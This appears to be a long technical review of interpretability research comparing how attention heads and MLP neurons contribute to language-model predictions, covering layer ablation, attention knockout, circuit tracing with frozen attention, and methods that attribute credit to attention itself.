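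Most importantly, these studies removed mainly late attention layers, after earlier ones had moved much of the information between positions. Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) found in *First Attentions Last* that removing all of GPT-2's attention layers made it much worse at predicting text, and that removing only the first did far more harm than removing any later one. The Llama and Mistral results therefore show only that a model can do without some of its attention layers when it keeps the rest, not that it doesn't need attention.

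### The same accuracy with different explanations

Tropeano and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens to explanations when a model loses attention layers but remains accurate. They removed up to 16 attention layers from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, starting with the layers that changed their input least, and tested the models on eight data sets. At each stage they used two standard methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, to estimate how much each input word mattered to the prediction.

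They scored these explanations with DeYoung and colleagues' graded versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which remove or keep the most important 10% to 50% of tokens. A higher comprehensiveness score suggests a more faithful explanation.

In most cases, removing up to eight layers lowered accuracy by less than 0.06, but the explanations often became less faithful. For example, without eight attention layers, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell only from 0.777 to 0.765, while the comprehensiveness of its LIME explanations fell from 0.282 to 0.112.

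| Model | Explanations became less faithful | Calibration became worse |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16 of 16 | 7 of 8 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 of 16 | 7 of 8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 16 of 16 | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 16 of 16 | 5 of 8 |

The first column of results counts combinations of data set and explanation method, and the second counts data sets. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, often got worse even when accuracy hardly changed, although for the Qwen models it improved on sentiment analysis. The explanations remained about as plausible, matching the words people had marked as relevant nearly as well as before.

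Some of the loss of faithfulness may not be real. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that both scores depend on the model's confidence, which tended to fall as they removed layers, and that a less confident model has less confidence to lose. LIME and Kernel SHAP also score words, so the results don't show whether attention or neurons produced the prediction. Tropeano and colleagues didn't test removing MLP layers for comparison, because doing so damages predictions too much for explanations of them to be meaningful.

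Still, this is evidence that something important can change in a model even when its prediction survives. The model can keep giving the right answers while its confidence and its response to particular words change considerably.

### Whether the benchmarks need attention

A defender of attention could reply that average benchmark scores are the wrong test. Attention lets a model retrieve information from far back in a text, and answering a short multiple-choice question may require little of that.

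Good evidence supports this reply. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) tested how well six GPT-Neo and Pythia models could recite memorised training passages when attention was bypassed in one block at a time. Setting the attention output to zero made the models produce gibberish, so Menta et al. instead made each position attend only to itself. This stops the layer from moving information between positions but still lets it add to the residual stream.

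In the early blocks, this reduced benchmark accuracy to chance. In many of the later blocks, it hardly affected the benchmarks but made the models much worse at reciting the passages word for word. The effect was smaller in larger models. Tasks that depend on understanding a passage, such as predicting its last word, also suffered more than reasoning tasks. If Menta and colleagues had looked only at the reasoning benchmarks, they might have concluded that the later attention layers did almost nothing.

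Men and colleagues found something similar when they removed whole layers, including both attention and MLP. Removing 27% of Llama 2 7B's parameters lowered its MMLU score only from 45.39 to 43.96, but its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.40 to 0.67. This shows that a multiple-choice exam can miss a large loss of ability, but it doesn't separate the effects of attention from those of the neurons.

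Even the Llama 2 results vary by task. On MMLU, skipping the late attention layers did more harm than skipping the late MLP layers in both models. This may be because MMLU usually requires a model to name the letter of the right option, which it has to look up in the prompt, whereas ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because skipping MLP layers did more harm when Tyukin and colleagues kept the last layer and skipped the ones before it.

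The reply is good, but it also applies to neurons. If a benchmark can fail to reveal the loss of attention layers because its questions can be answered without them, three classification tasks can fail to reveal the loss of neurons for the same reason.

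## What attention contributes that a list of neurons omits

Experiments that directly interfere with attention give better evidence of what it does. In the "Nobel Peace" model, a list of neurons omits what the head adds directly to the lead of "Prize" and the fact that the head causes the neurons' activity. Both omissions also occur in real language models.

### Blocking one position from reading another

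In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed attention knockout, a method that stops one position from attending to another at chosen layers. It sets the matching score between the two positions to minus infinity before the softmax in every head of those layers, so the attention weight between them becomes zero. Left-to-right models hide later words in the same way.

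When attention knockout blocks a word, the remaining attention weights still add up to 1. Suppose the last position gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three words. Blocking the first word raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Knockout therefore removes one word's content and also amplifies the others, and some of the damage to the prediction may come from the amplification.

Information can also leak around the block, because the last position may have received information about the word in an earlier layer, or may get it from a third position that did. Geva and colleagues reduced this problem by blocking neighbouring layers together, nine of the 48 in a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model and five of the 28 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Some information may still leak, so a small drop in the answer's probability doesn't show that a route was unimportant as reliably as a large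 drop shows that it mattered.

### Recalling a fact

Geva and colleagues tested each model on about 1,200 factual sentences that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". In the middle and upper layers, blocking the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words cut the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation ("is owned by") apparently reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

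To see what information the subject's position held by then, they compared the vector at its last token with the model's vocabulary and took the 50 best matches. In the later layers, close to half of these were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, compared with only 4% for the average of the subject's embeddings in GPT-2. MLP layers did most of this enrichment. Setting the early MLP outputs at that position to zero for ten layers in a row cut the share of related words by about 88%, whereas doing the same to attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

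Attention layers did more than MLP layers in the last step, picking out the one fact needed to complete the sentence. Geva and colleagues checked which token each layer's output at the last position favoured most. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer favoured the model's eventual answer in 68.2% of sentences, and at least one MLP layer did so in 31.3%. Both kinds of layer favoured the answer in some sentences and neither did in others, so the two percentages aren't shares of a whole.

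At the subject's position, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads weren't simply passing on a finished answer. Geva and colleagues found the link between subject and answer in a single head's value and output matrices in 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. This supports Yu and colleagues' idea that attention encodes knowledge, if they meant its learned matrices.

Reading a layer's output as a list of favoured words is only an approximation, and it doesn't prove that the output caused the answer. But the heads clearly depended on the earlier enrichment. When Geva and colleagues supplied the heads with the subject's vectors from early layers, the rate at which attention produced the answer fell by up to half. In these models, attention produced many of the answers from information that neurons had added earlier.

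This division of labour doesn't hold in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to factual recall at the subject's last token than MLP layers do, whereas in GPT-2 the MLP layers contribute more.

### Copying a name, and suppressing a copy

Attention's direct role is easiest to see when the answer is already in the prompt. For example, "John and Mary went out, and Mary gave a drink to" should continue with "John". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains that GPT-2 Small completes such sentences mainly with three name-mover heads, the same ones that Gong and colleagues removed.

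1. Earlier heads detect that "Mary" occurs twice and carry this information to the last position.
2. The information changes the name movers' queries there, so that they match "John" better than "Mary".
3. The name movers attend mainly to "John". Their value and output matrices turn the vector at that position into one that raises the score of "John".
4. The name movers add this vector to the stream at the last position, where the model reads off its prediction.

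Suppose that a name mover head gives "John" a weight of 0.7 and "Mary" a weight of 0.1, and that its matrices turn each name into a vector that, at full weight, would add 4 points to that name's score. The head adds 0.7 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.4 points to the lead of "John" over "Mary". No neuron takes part in this step, so a list of neurons omits all 2.4 points. Elhage and colleagues found copying heads in small transformers that had no MLP layers, for which a list of neurons would be empty.

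A head can also make the right answer more likely by lowering the score of a wrong one. McDougall and colleagues studied a head in GPT-2 Small that does this. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word is already in the text. The head's query at the last position reflects this prediction, so the head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

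Most of this head's effect on the model's predictions went directly to the output, not through later layers. To test how much of the head's behaviour their description covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except attending to words that the model is about to repeat and lowering those words' scores. On ordinary web text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output.

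The same mechanism explains some self-repair. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers, this head and a similar one had less copying to suppress, and the change in these two heads made up 39% of the compensation.

Even an attention head that writes directly to the output may depend on neurons. To work out what one such head responds to, McDougall and colleagues represented each word by the output of the first MLP layer instead of its raw embedding.

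As Neo and colleagues point out, copying also can't explain the prediction of a word that isn't in the text. In two of Yu and colleagues' three tasks, the model chooses a label through an added classifier, so it doesn't need to copy a word. Attention could still write directly to the vector that the classifier reads, but evidence about copying heads doesn't show how often that happens.

### Why a neuron fires

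When attention works through neurons, a list of neurons shows which ones were active but not why. Neo and colleagues describe a GPT-2 neuron that promotes the word "as". One head activates it in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". When they zeroed heads of this kind, the promoted word lost more probability in contexts where the head was active than in others. This supports their account of what the heads do, but the losses were small. Neo and colleagues suggest this may be because other heads are active in the same contexts or because backup heads compensate.

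Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, measured how far back in the text a neuron's causes lie. They picked 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and searched 1,000 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens, for the 20 passages where each neuron responded most strongly. They then used gradients to divide the neuron's activation m among the tokens of the passage:

contribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

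where xᵢ is the token's embedding. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more and more of the explanation lay further back.

Only attention moves information between positions, so other words can affect a neuron only through attention, whether they are two tokens away or a hundred. The distance result therefore understates how much the neurons depended on attention. However, that result comes from the passages where each neuron was most active, and weaker activations may have more local causes.

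Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, looked for the components that determine whether a neuron fires. A neuron's input is a sum over everything earlier in the model:

input = (1/Z) Σₛ cₛ (w · uₛ) + b

Here w is the neuron's input weights, uₛ is the direction that component s writes to the stream, cₛ is how strongly it writes on this occasion, Z is the normalisation factor and b is a constant. The components include every earlier neuron and every dimension of the attention layers' outputs. Knittel and Pfister ranked them by how much their contribution varies from one input to another:

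relevance of s = (w · uₛ)² · Var(cₛ/Z)

A component scores highly if it writes in a direction the neuron is sensitive to and its activity varies a lot. A component that always contributes the same amount can't explain why the neuron fires on some inputs and not others.

In four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B, they then kept the highest-ranked components at their actual values and replaced the rest with their averages. With only 5% of the components kept, the reconstructed input still distinguished active from inactive cases well in most layers. A randomly chosen active case had a higher reconstructed input than a randomly chosen inactive one more than 90% of the time.

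A neuron halfway up the largest GPT-2 model has about 190,000 components before it, so even 5% is more than 9,000, though only some of them are active on any given input. Errors also built up when Knittel and Pfister applied the method to every layer at once. As the share of components fell, choosing them separately for each neuron lost its advantage over a general ranking between 10% and 5% in the two smallest GPT-2 models, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

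The method shows that the selected components are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. It can trace a neuron's activation to a limited set of sources, which include attention outputs as well as other neurons. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the MLP layers relied particularly heavily on attention layers. But an attention output mixes information from several positions, and the method doesn't separate their contributions.

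### How the balance varies by task

Several recent papers compare attention and MLP layers on a particular task, and they disagree about which matters more.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that attention had a larger effect than MLPs. In one experiment, they asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether a goal was short-term, such as cooking dinner for the family, or long-term, such as becoming a top chef. They ran the model on one goal, replaced a single layer's attention output or MLP output with its value from the opposite goal, and measured how much the answer shifted. They used 160 pairs of goals, all of which the model had classified correctly.

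At the final token, the strongest attention layer moved the answer about 2.4 times as far as the strongest MLP layer. But attention at the final token carries information computed at earlier positions, so replacing its output also replaces whatever neurons at those positions contributed to it. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues replaced layer outputs at all positions at once, a group of MLP layers in the first half of the model also mattered, although they had shown no such effect at the final token.

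They also tested the model's actual preferences by having it choose between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. The same attention layer had the largest effect, at about 0.56 on a scale where 1 is a complete change. The next attention layer, at about 0.31, was only slightly ahead of the strongest MLP layer, at about 0.27.

Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, found that MLP layers contributed more than attention when a model with 8 billion parameters transformed sentences, for example by turning "She can swim" into "Can she swim?". They set the output of each attention head and each MLP layer to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much the probability of the correct token fell. MLP layers accounted for 65% of the total drop and attention for 35%.

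This method probably favours the MLP layers, because it removes whole MLP layers but only one attention head at a time. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may have no effect, so the total would include neither head's contribution. Chen, Miller and colleagues report that several heads contributed to each transformation and that none was a bottleneck.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, describe a sequence of steps in which each kind of layer has a different role. They studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

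- In the early layers, attention carries "not" to the position of "amphibian". By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the vector there whether the phrase was negated.
- Around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, attention carries a combined representation of "not an amphibian" to the last position. Disabling attention there sharply reduced accuracy.
- Later MLP layers turn this representation into specific answers. For "not in Asia", the attention output favoured "America", and part of a later MLP output favoured "England", "London" and "Paris".

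The evidence for the last step is the weakest. Zhou and colleagues inspected about 20 examples by hand and found interpretable MLP features that promoted the answer in eight of them. The evidence that attention carries a combined "not Y" covers more examples, but the test was lenient. In more than 80% of examples, another language model found at least one related word among the ten that attention promoted most, but a match in any of nine layers counted.

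Zhou and colleagues disabled attention by letting each position attend only to itself and the first token. They chose this method because 64% to 80% of the last position's attention already goes to those two positions, so the model should stay closer to its normal operation than if they had zeroed the layer.

Some attention heads in the middle and later layers also made the answer worse. They promote words that often occur with "amphibian", such as "frog", whether or not the prompt contains "not". With attention disabled from layer 17 onwards, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right answer above the wrong one on 67.8% of the negated prompts, up from 50.5%. Attention was thus necessary for processing the negation, but it was also a major reason the model got it wrong.

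### Why the shares can't be averaged

Averaging these results into a general share for attention would be a mistake. The 2.4 is a ratio between the strongest single layers at one position, whereas the 65% is a sum over the whole model. One experiment swapped in activations from another prompt, which affects only information that differs between the two prompts, while the other set activations to zero, which removes all the information they carry. In the negation task, the heads that process "not" and the heads that ignore it have large but opposing effects, which could cancel in a single figure and make attention look unimportant.

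The share depends on the measure, even for one model and one prompt. Leaving aside the embedding and the bias, the head and the two neurons in the "Nobel Peace" model compare as follows.

| Measure | Head | Neurons | Head's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to the lead | 1.5 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Fall in the lead when set to zero | 4.0 | 2.5 | 62% |

The neurons score higher on the first measure and the head scores higher on the second, even though the model is the same. The two falls add up to 6.5 points, more than the lead of 3.5, because the 2.5 points that the head produced through the neurons count twice. Any percentage calculated by adding separate ablations can double-count effects in this way. A claim that attention accounts for some share of a prediction therefore means little unless it specifies the task, the positions, the intervention and the measure.

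### What a list of neurons still captures

Defenders of neuron-level explanations can reasonably answer part of this case. When attention affects a prediction by activating neurons, the list includes that effect as those neurons' contributions. In the "Nobel Peace" model, the list includes 2.5 of the 4.0 points that depend on the head. It doesn't show that those points came from the head, but every explanation leaves out some earlier causes, and one that included the head could still omit what caused the head's output.

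Someone who wants to know what in the prompt led to the prediction needs to know about the attention head, but it may not matter for deciding which neurons to edit to make "Prize" less likely. For example, the "number" neuron that Neo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Large can top the list both after "debuted at" and after "account", even though the model responded to different things in each case.

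The reply doesn't help with answers that attention writes directly to the output. When a name mover head raises the score for "John", that increase never passes through a later neuron, so no neuron in the list accounts for it.

However, some of what seems to be missing is the work of neurons at other positions. In factual recall, the neurons that gather information about "Beats Music" are active at the subject's position, so a list that covers only the last position omits them. Arora and colleagues found that, more than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the next token was at a position before the one where the prediction was made. A list that covered every position could include these neurons, but not the attention heads that carried their output forward. If Yu and colleagues' experiment switched off neurons only at the last position, neurons at earlier positions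 may also have helped produce the predictions that survived.

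## Tracing circuits through neurons and through attention

A list of neurons explains more if it covers every token position and comes with a test of how much of the prediction it preserves. Arora and colleagues' paper on neuron circuits offers both, and makes the best case so far for explaining predictions through neurons. Many researchers think single neurons are too hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. They usually train a second network instead, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few learned directions called features. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of plain neurons are about as small and faithful as circuits made of these features.

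### Scoring neurons with RelP

Their scoring method, RelP, starts with an ordinary run of the model on one input. It then treats three things from that run as constants: the attention weights, the factor that normalises the stream, and the nonlinear part of each neuron's activation function. What remains is close to linear, so a single gradient shows how a change in one neuron would carry through to the output. In gated MLP layers the model still multiplies two varying quantities, and RelP halves the gradient there to avoid counting the same effect twice. A neuron's score is

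score = (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a

where a is its activation on the sentence in question, a′ is its activation on a contrasting sentence, and m is the lead of the right answer over the wrong one. If there is no contrasting sentence, a′ is zero. Integrated gradients, which Yu and colleagues used, needs several gradients for each input (ten in Arora and colleagues' version), and they found it less accurate in almost every comparison.

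Arora and colleagues' main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", and the contrasting sentence begins with "The athletes". They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of sentences for choosing the neurons and 40 more for testing them. They tested the highest-scoring neurons with mean ablation, first keeping only these neurons and then removing only these.

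Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with roughly 460,000 neurons at every token position. When they used the dimensions of the MLP layers' outputs instead of the neurons, they needed circuits about 100 times as large.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP picked out 257 neurons, from which they selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer, mostly as the group's label would suggest. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron switched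 the top answer from the capital to the state.

This shows that some neurons have interpretable roles and strong effects, but it doesn't show that the 23 neurons explain the answer, because Arora and colleagues picked them by hand, set the strength of each change separately, and never tested whether the 23 suffice.

### Sufficient given attention

In the agreement test, Arora and colleagues set only neurons to their average values. The embeddings and all the attention layers still ran, and the heads recomputed their attention weights from the altered residual stream. RelP freezes those weights only while it calculates scores. In two of the four patterns, including the one about the athlete, the subject comes before the last word. Neurons at "athlete" may register that the subject is singular, but only attention can carry this information to "like", where the model must predict the verb.

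The 200 neurons are therefore sufficient given attention. They preserve the prediction when the other neurons carry no information about the sentence, provided the attention layers still work. This is a claim about which neurons matter, and it says little about how much neurons matter compared with attention. The definition of faithfulness makes this plain:

faithfulness = (lead with the circuit − lead with no circuit) / (full lead − lead with no circuit)

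Faithfulness can be near 1 whether neurons contribute a lot or a little, because "no circuit" here means that every neuron is set to its average while attention runs as usual. Suppose the full lead is 4 points, averaging all the neurons reduces it to 1, and keeping the circuit brings it back to 3.9. Faithfulness is then 2.9/3, or 0.97. If averaging all the neurons instead left a lead of 3.7 and keeping the circuit brought it back to 3.99, faithfulness would also be 0.97, although the neurons would account for only 0.3 of the 4 points.

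Subtracting this baseline still clearly improves on the 2024 experiment. If the random neuron in that experiment is the baseline, OPT's top neuron recovered only about 0.3% of the missing MNLI predictions.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, left even more of the model intact. They gave three Llama 3 models the same arithmetic as symbols, Python code and word problems, and looked for neurons that mattered in all three formats. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they set the other neurons from layer 16 upwards to their average values and left every attention head and all earlier layers unchanged. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 neurons in each of these layers brought performance close to the full model's. Multiplication and division needed more.

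Their baseline was also different, because it averaged the attention heads as well as the neurons. The circuit's score therefore includes whatever the heads and the first 16 layers achieved without the chosen neurons. A comparison with random neurons partly corrects for this, and the chosen neurons always did better.

| Experiment | What kept running in full | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, classification | Attention, embeddings and perhaps many neurons | None |
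| Arora and colleagues, agreement | Attention and embeddings | All neurons averaged, attention running |
| Naganna and colleagues, arithmetic | Attention, embeddings and all layers before the 16th | Neurons and attention heads averaged |

Naganna and colleagues also took sums that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. These neurons clearly carry the answer, but in the successful run attention had already brought the numbers together, so the experiment doesn't show that the neurons could have worked out the sum without it. Naganna and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to late MLP layers, with attention and the earlier layers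 intact.

"Sufficient" can also mean that a few units can force an answer. In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fixed an average of about 1.5 units in Gemma-2-2B, setting each to 6.5 times the highest activation they had recorded. The model kept its answer on 92% of altered versions of a film-review sentence. This is useful for controlling a model, but it is weak evidence about how the model reaches the same answer with normal activations.

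### What frozen attention leaves out

A neuron can also affect a prediction by changing where a head attends. RelP misses this effect because it treats the attention weights as constants.

Suppose the stream in the "Nobel Peace" model has a third dimension, which only the head's query uses. An earlier neuron writes to it at "Peace", which raises the matching score for "Nobel" from 0 to 1.39. Without that neuron, the head would divide its attention equally between the two words, and the lead of "Prize" would fall from 3.5 to 1.4. RelP still gives the neuron a score of zero, because it freezes the attention weights, and nothing the neuron writes can then affect the output.

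Ablation would reveal such a neuron, since the heads recompute their attention weights when it is removed. The near-perfect faithfulness scores suggest that neurons of this kind mattered little for subject-verb agreement, or that their average activations were adequate substitutes for the actual ones. Other tasks may depend on these neurons much more.

The same limit applies to attribution graphs, the most widely used way to draw a circuit for a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLP layers with a transcoder, a network that imitates them using features, only a few of which are active at a time. The graph's main nodes are the active features, and its edges show how strongly each one influences later features and the output. The model's attention layers stay in place with their weights frozen, so attention appears only in the edges,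 as a route from one feature to another. Arora and colleagues' ADAG system builds neuron graphs the same way, with input tokens, neurons and outputs as the only nodes.

One advantage of freezing the weights is that contributions add up. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses this method to trace an image generator. Before a graph is pruned, its contributions plus a constant equal the input of the feature being explained. Using neurons instead of a transcoder avoids one source of error, because a transcoder only approximates the MLP layers. A circuit found with a transcoder may cover only part of the model's mechanism, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found no consistent winner when both used 10 to 100 active units. One family of transcoders captured more of the computation than neurons did,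 but another didn't. The weights are still frozen whether the circuit is traced through neurons or a transcoder.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, show how much this can matter. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. This edge shows what information the attention heads moved and from which position, but not why they attended to "Sally" instead of another word. Kamath and colleagues, several of whom had developed the original graphs, say that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

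### Explaining why a head attends to a word

Kamath and colleagues' solution relies on the way a head calculates its matching scores. Leaving aside the division by √d, the score between the query position q and the key position k is

score = x_q W_Q W_Kᵀ x_kᵀ

If one writes each stream vector as a sum of features, with activations a and b and directions v, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

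score = Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g (v_f W_Q W_Kᵀ v_gᵀ)

Each term measures how much one feature at the query position and one at the key position together add to the attention score. Other terms account for constants and for the part of each vector that the features don't capture.

The next table uses invented numbers for a head at the second "Aunt" that scores the word "Sally".

| Feature at "Aunt" | With "first name" at "Sally" | With "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally" |
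|---|---|---|
| "A name comes next" | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| "Aunt" | 0.1 | 2.7 |

Most of the score of 4.0 comes from one pair. Kamath and colleagues found something similar in Haiku, where the relevant heads appear to combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could match at "Sally", but kept it for the rest of the model. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

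The most instructive case is a question about whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" if the question says red instead. In both cases the graph led back to features at the word "banana", and the differences between those features didn't explain the different answers. However, different heads carried the information. One set attended to "banana" when the colour was right, and another set when it was wrong. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer switched from "Yes" to "No". A list of features or neurons at "banana" would not have shown the step that decided the answer.

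Feature pairs explain matching scores, but not attention weights, because a weight also depends on the scores of the other words. Suppose "Sally" competes only with "Tom", a first name with a score of 1.1. The softmax then gives "Sally" a weight of 0.95. If the text mentioned an Aunt Jane instead of Tom, and "Jane" scored 4.0, the same as "Sally", the weight on "Sally" would be 0.5, although every number in the table would be the same. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of competing words, but they have no automatic way to find the words that matter.

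Researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge of the graph. This is hard with transcoder features, because the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. A head's share of an edge is then the product of the source feature's activation, the target feature's activation, the attention weight, and how well the head's value and output matrices turn the source feature's direction into the target's.

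This makes the steps through the MLP layers nonlinear, so attributions there may hold only for the one prompt or make no sense to a reader. The autoencoders also miss part of each vector. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Kamath and colleagues could show that heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, but because of unexplained error they could not trace much of how the model had computed that feature. They report a handful of worked examples on one model and no overall score, so their results show that the method can find the missing step but not how often it does.

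*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) takes a related approach, splitting the space in which an attention head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. A word gets a high score when its key aligns with the query in one of these parts.

### Replacing the attention layers as well

Another option is to give attention its own nodes in the graph. According to the page for OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* software, the team introduced Complete Replacement Models in February 2026. These replace the MLP layers with transcoders and the attention layers with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Like a transcoder, Lorsa breaks a layer's work into many small units, only a few of which are active at once.

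Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone draw such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Selecting an attention node shows the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to it, similar to those in Kamath and colleagues' method. Neuronpedia also shows a version of the Dallas graph with attention nodes, so a reader can now follow the answer back through a node that moved information and see why it attended to a particular word.

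However, a second set of trained parts now has to imitate the model, and its errors add to those of the first. Kamath and colleagues tried a different replacement for attention layers but gave it up because errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the attributions. Lorsa may do better, but a readable graph for the Dallas example isn't evidence that it does. Testing this would require measuring how much of the model's behaviour the complete replacement preserves.

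### Training a model to use less attention

Part of the difficulty is that so many heads and positions contribute to each edge. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, reduce their number by training the model further. They add a gate to every pair of positions in every head:

head output at position i = Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

Each gate Gᵢⱼ is either 1 or 0, and is more likely to be 1 the better the query matches the key. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, below a set limit. It gives more weight to prediction when the loss is above the limit, and closes more gates when the loss is below it. The gates act after the softmax, so the remaining weights needn't add up to 1. A head with nothing useful to gather can therefore close all its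 gates, and doesn't need an attention sink.

| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Gates still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. On a letter-copying task, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to account for 90% of the original GPT-2's behaviour and 9 for the sparse version. Across several tasks and both models, the sparse versions' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads than the originals' and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between positions.

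They then drew ten attribution graphs for each version of GPT-2 and measured how much of each edge depended on each head, and on each pair of key and query positions within a head. Accounting for 90% of an edge's attribution took, on average, 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original. Calculating these shares took minutes per graph instead of hours, because a closed gate contributes exactly zero. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

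However, the circuit belongs to a new model, and a similar loss doesn't guarantee that the original model worked in a similar way. The further training may have replaced a diffuse mechanism with a tidier one. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models, for example, made nearly the same predictions as the originals with very different attention. This doesn't matter if a developer deploys the sparse model, because the explanation then describes the model in use. But if the goal is to understand an existing model, the sparse circuit is only a hypothesis to test on the original. The evidence from graphs is also limited to GPT-2 with texts of 64 tokens, because training a transcoder for OLMo-7B would have cost too much.

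### Ranking heads and neurons together

A method can also leave the attention weights free to vary when it assigns scores. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, start from the output and work backwards, calculating at each layer which direction in the stream favours the answer. For the matching score between positions i and j, the rate at which a small increase helps the answer is

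rate = Aᵢⱼ (fⱼ − f̄) · t

where fⱼ is the vector that the head would bring from position j, f̄ is the head's current output, and t is the direction that favours the answer at that point. Attending more to a word helps if the word offers something better than what the head already gathers. This takes account of the competition between words.

In the "Nobel Peace" model, the rate for "Nobel" is 0.8 × (6.375 − 5.0) = 1.1, once t includes the effects through the two neurons. Multiplying this by the matching score of 1.39 gives the earlier neuron a credit of about 1.5 points. Removing the neuron actually causes a drop of 2.1 points, so the estimate is too low but much closer than RelP's zero. Jantsch and colleagues split the credit between this route and the ordinary one through the values. When they varied the split, their ranking of components was best with about 80% of the weight on queries,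 keys and neuron gates, which suggests that frozen attention discards a good deal of information about which components matter.

They tested their ranking on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by restoring components in order of rank to a silenced model, or removing them in the same order from an intact one. The table gives the average probability of the right answer on a set of factual sentences, as a percentage of its normal value. A good ranking should give a high figure in the first column and a low one in the second.

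| Order of components | Restoring the top-ranked | Removing the top-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.6 | 19.8 |
| Neurons, most active first | 27.6 | 0.4 |
| Heads, most active first | 93.4 | 0.7 |
| Heads and neurons, by Jantsch and colleagues' score | 123.5 | 0.0 |

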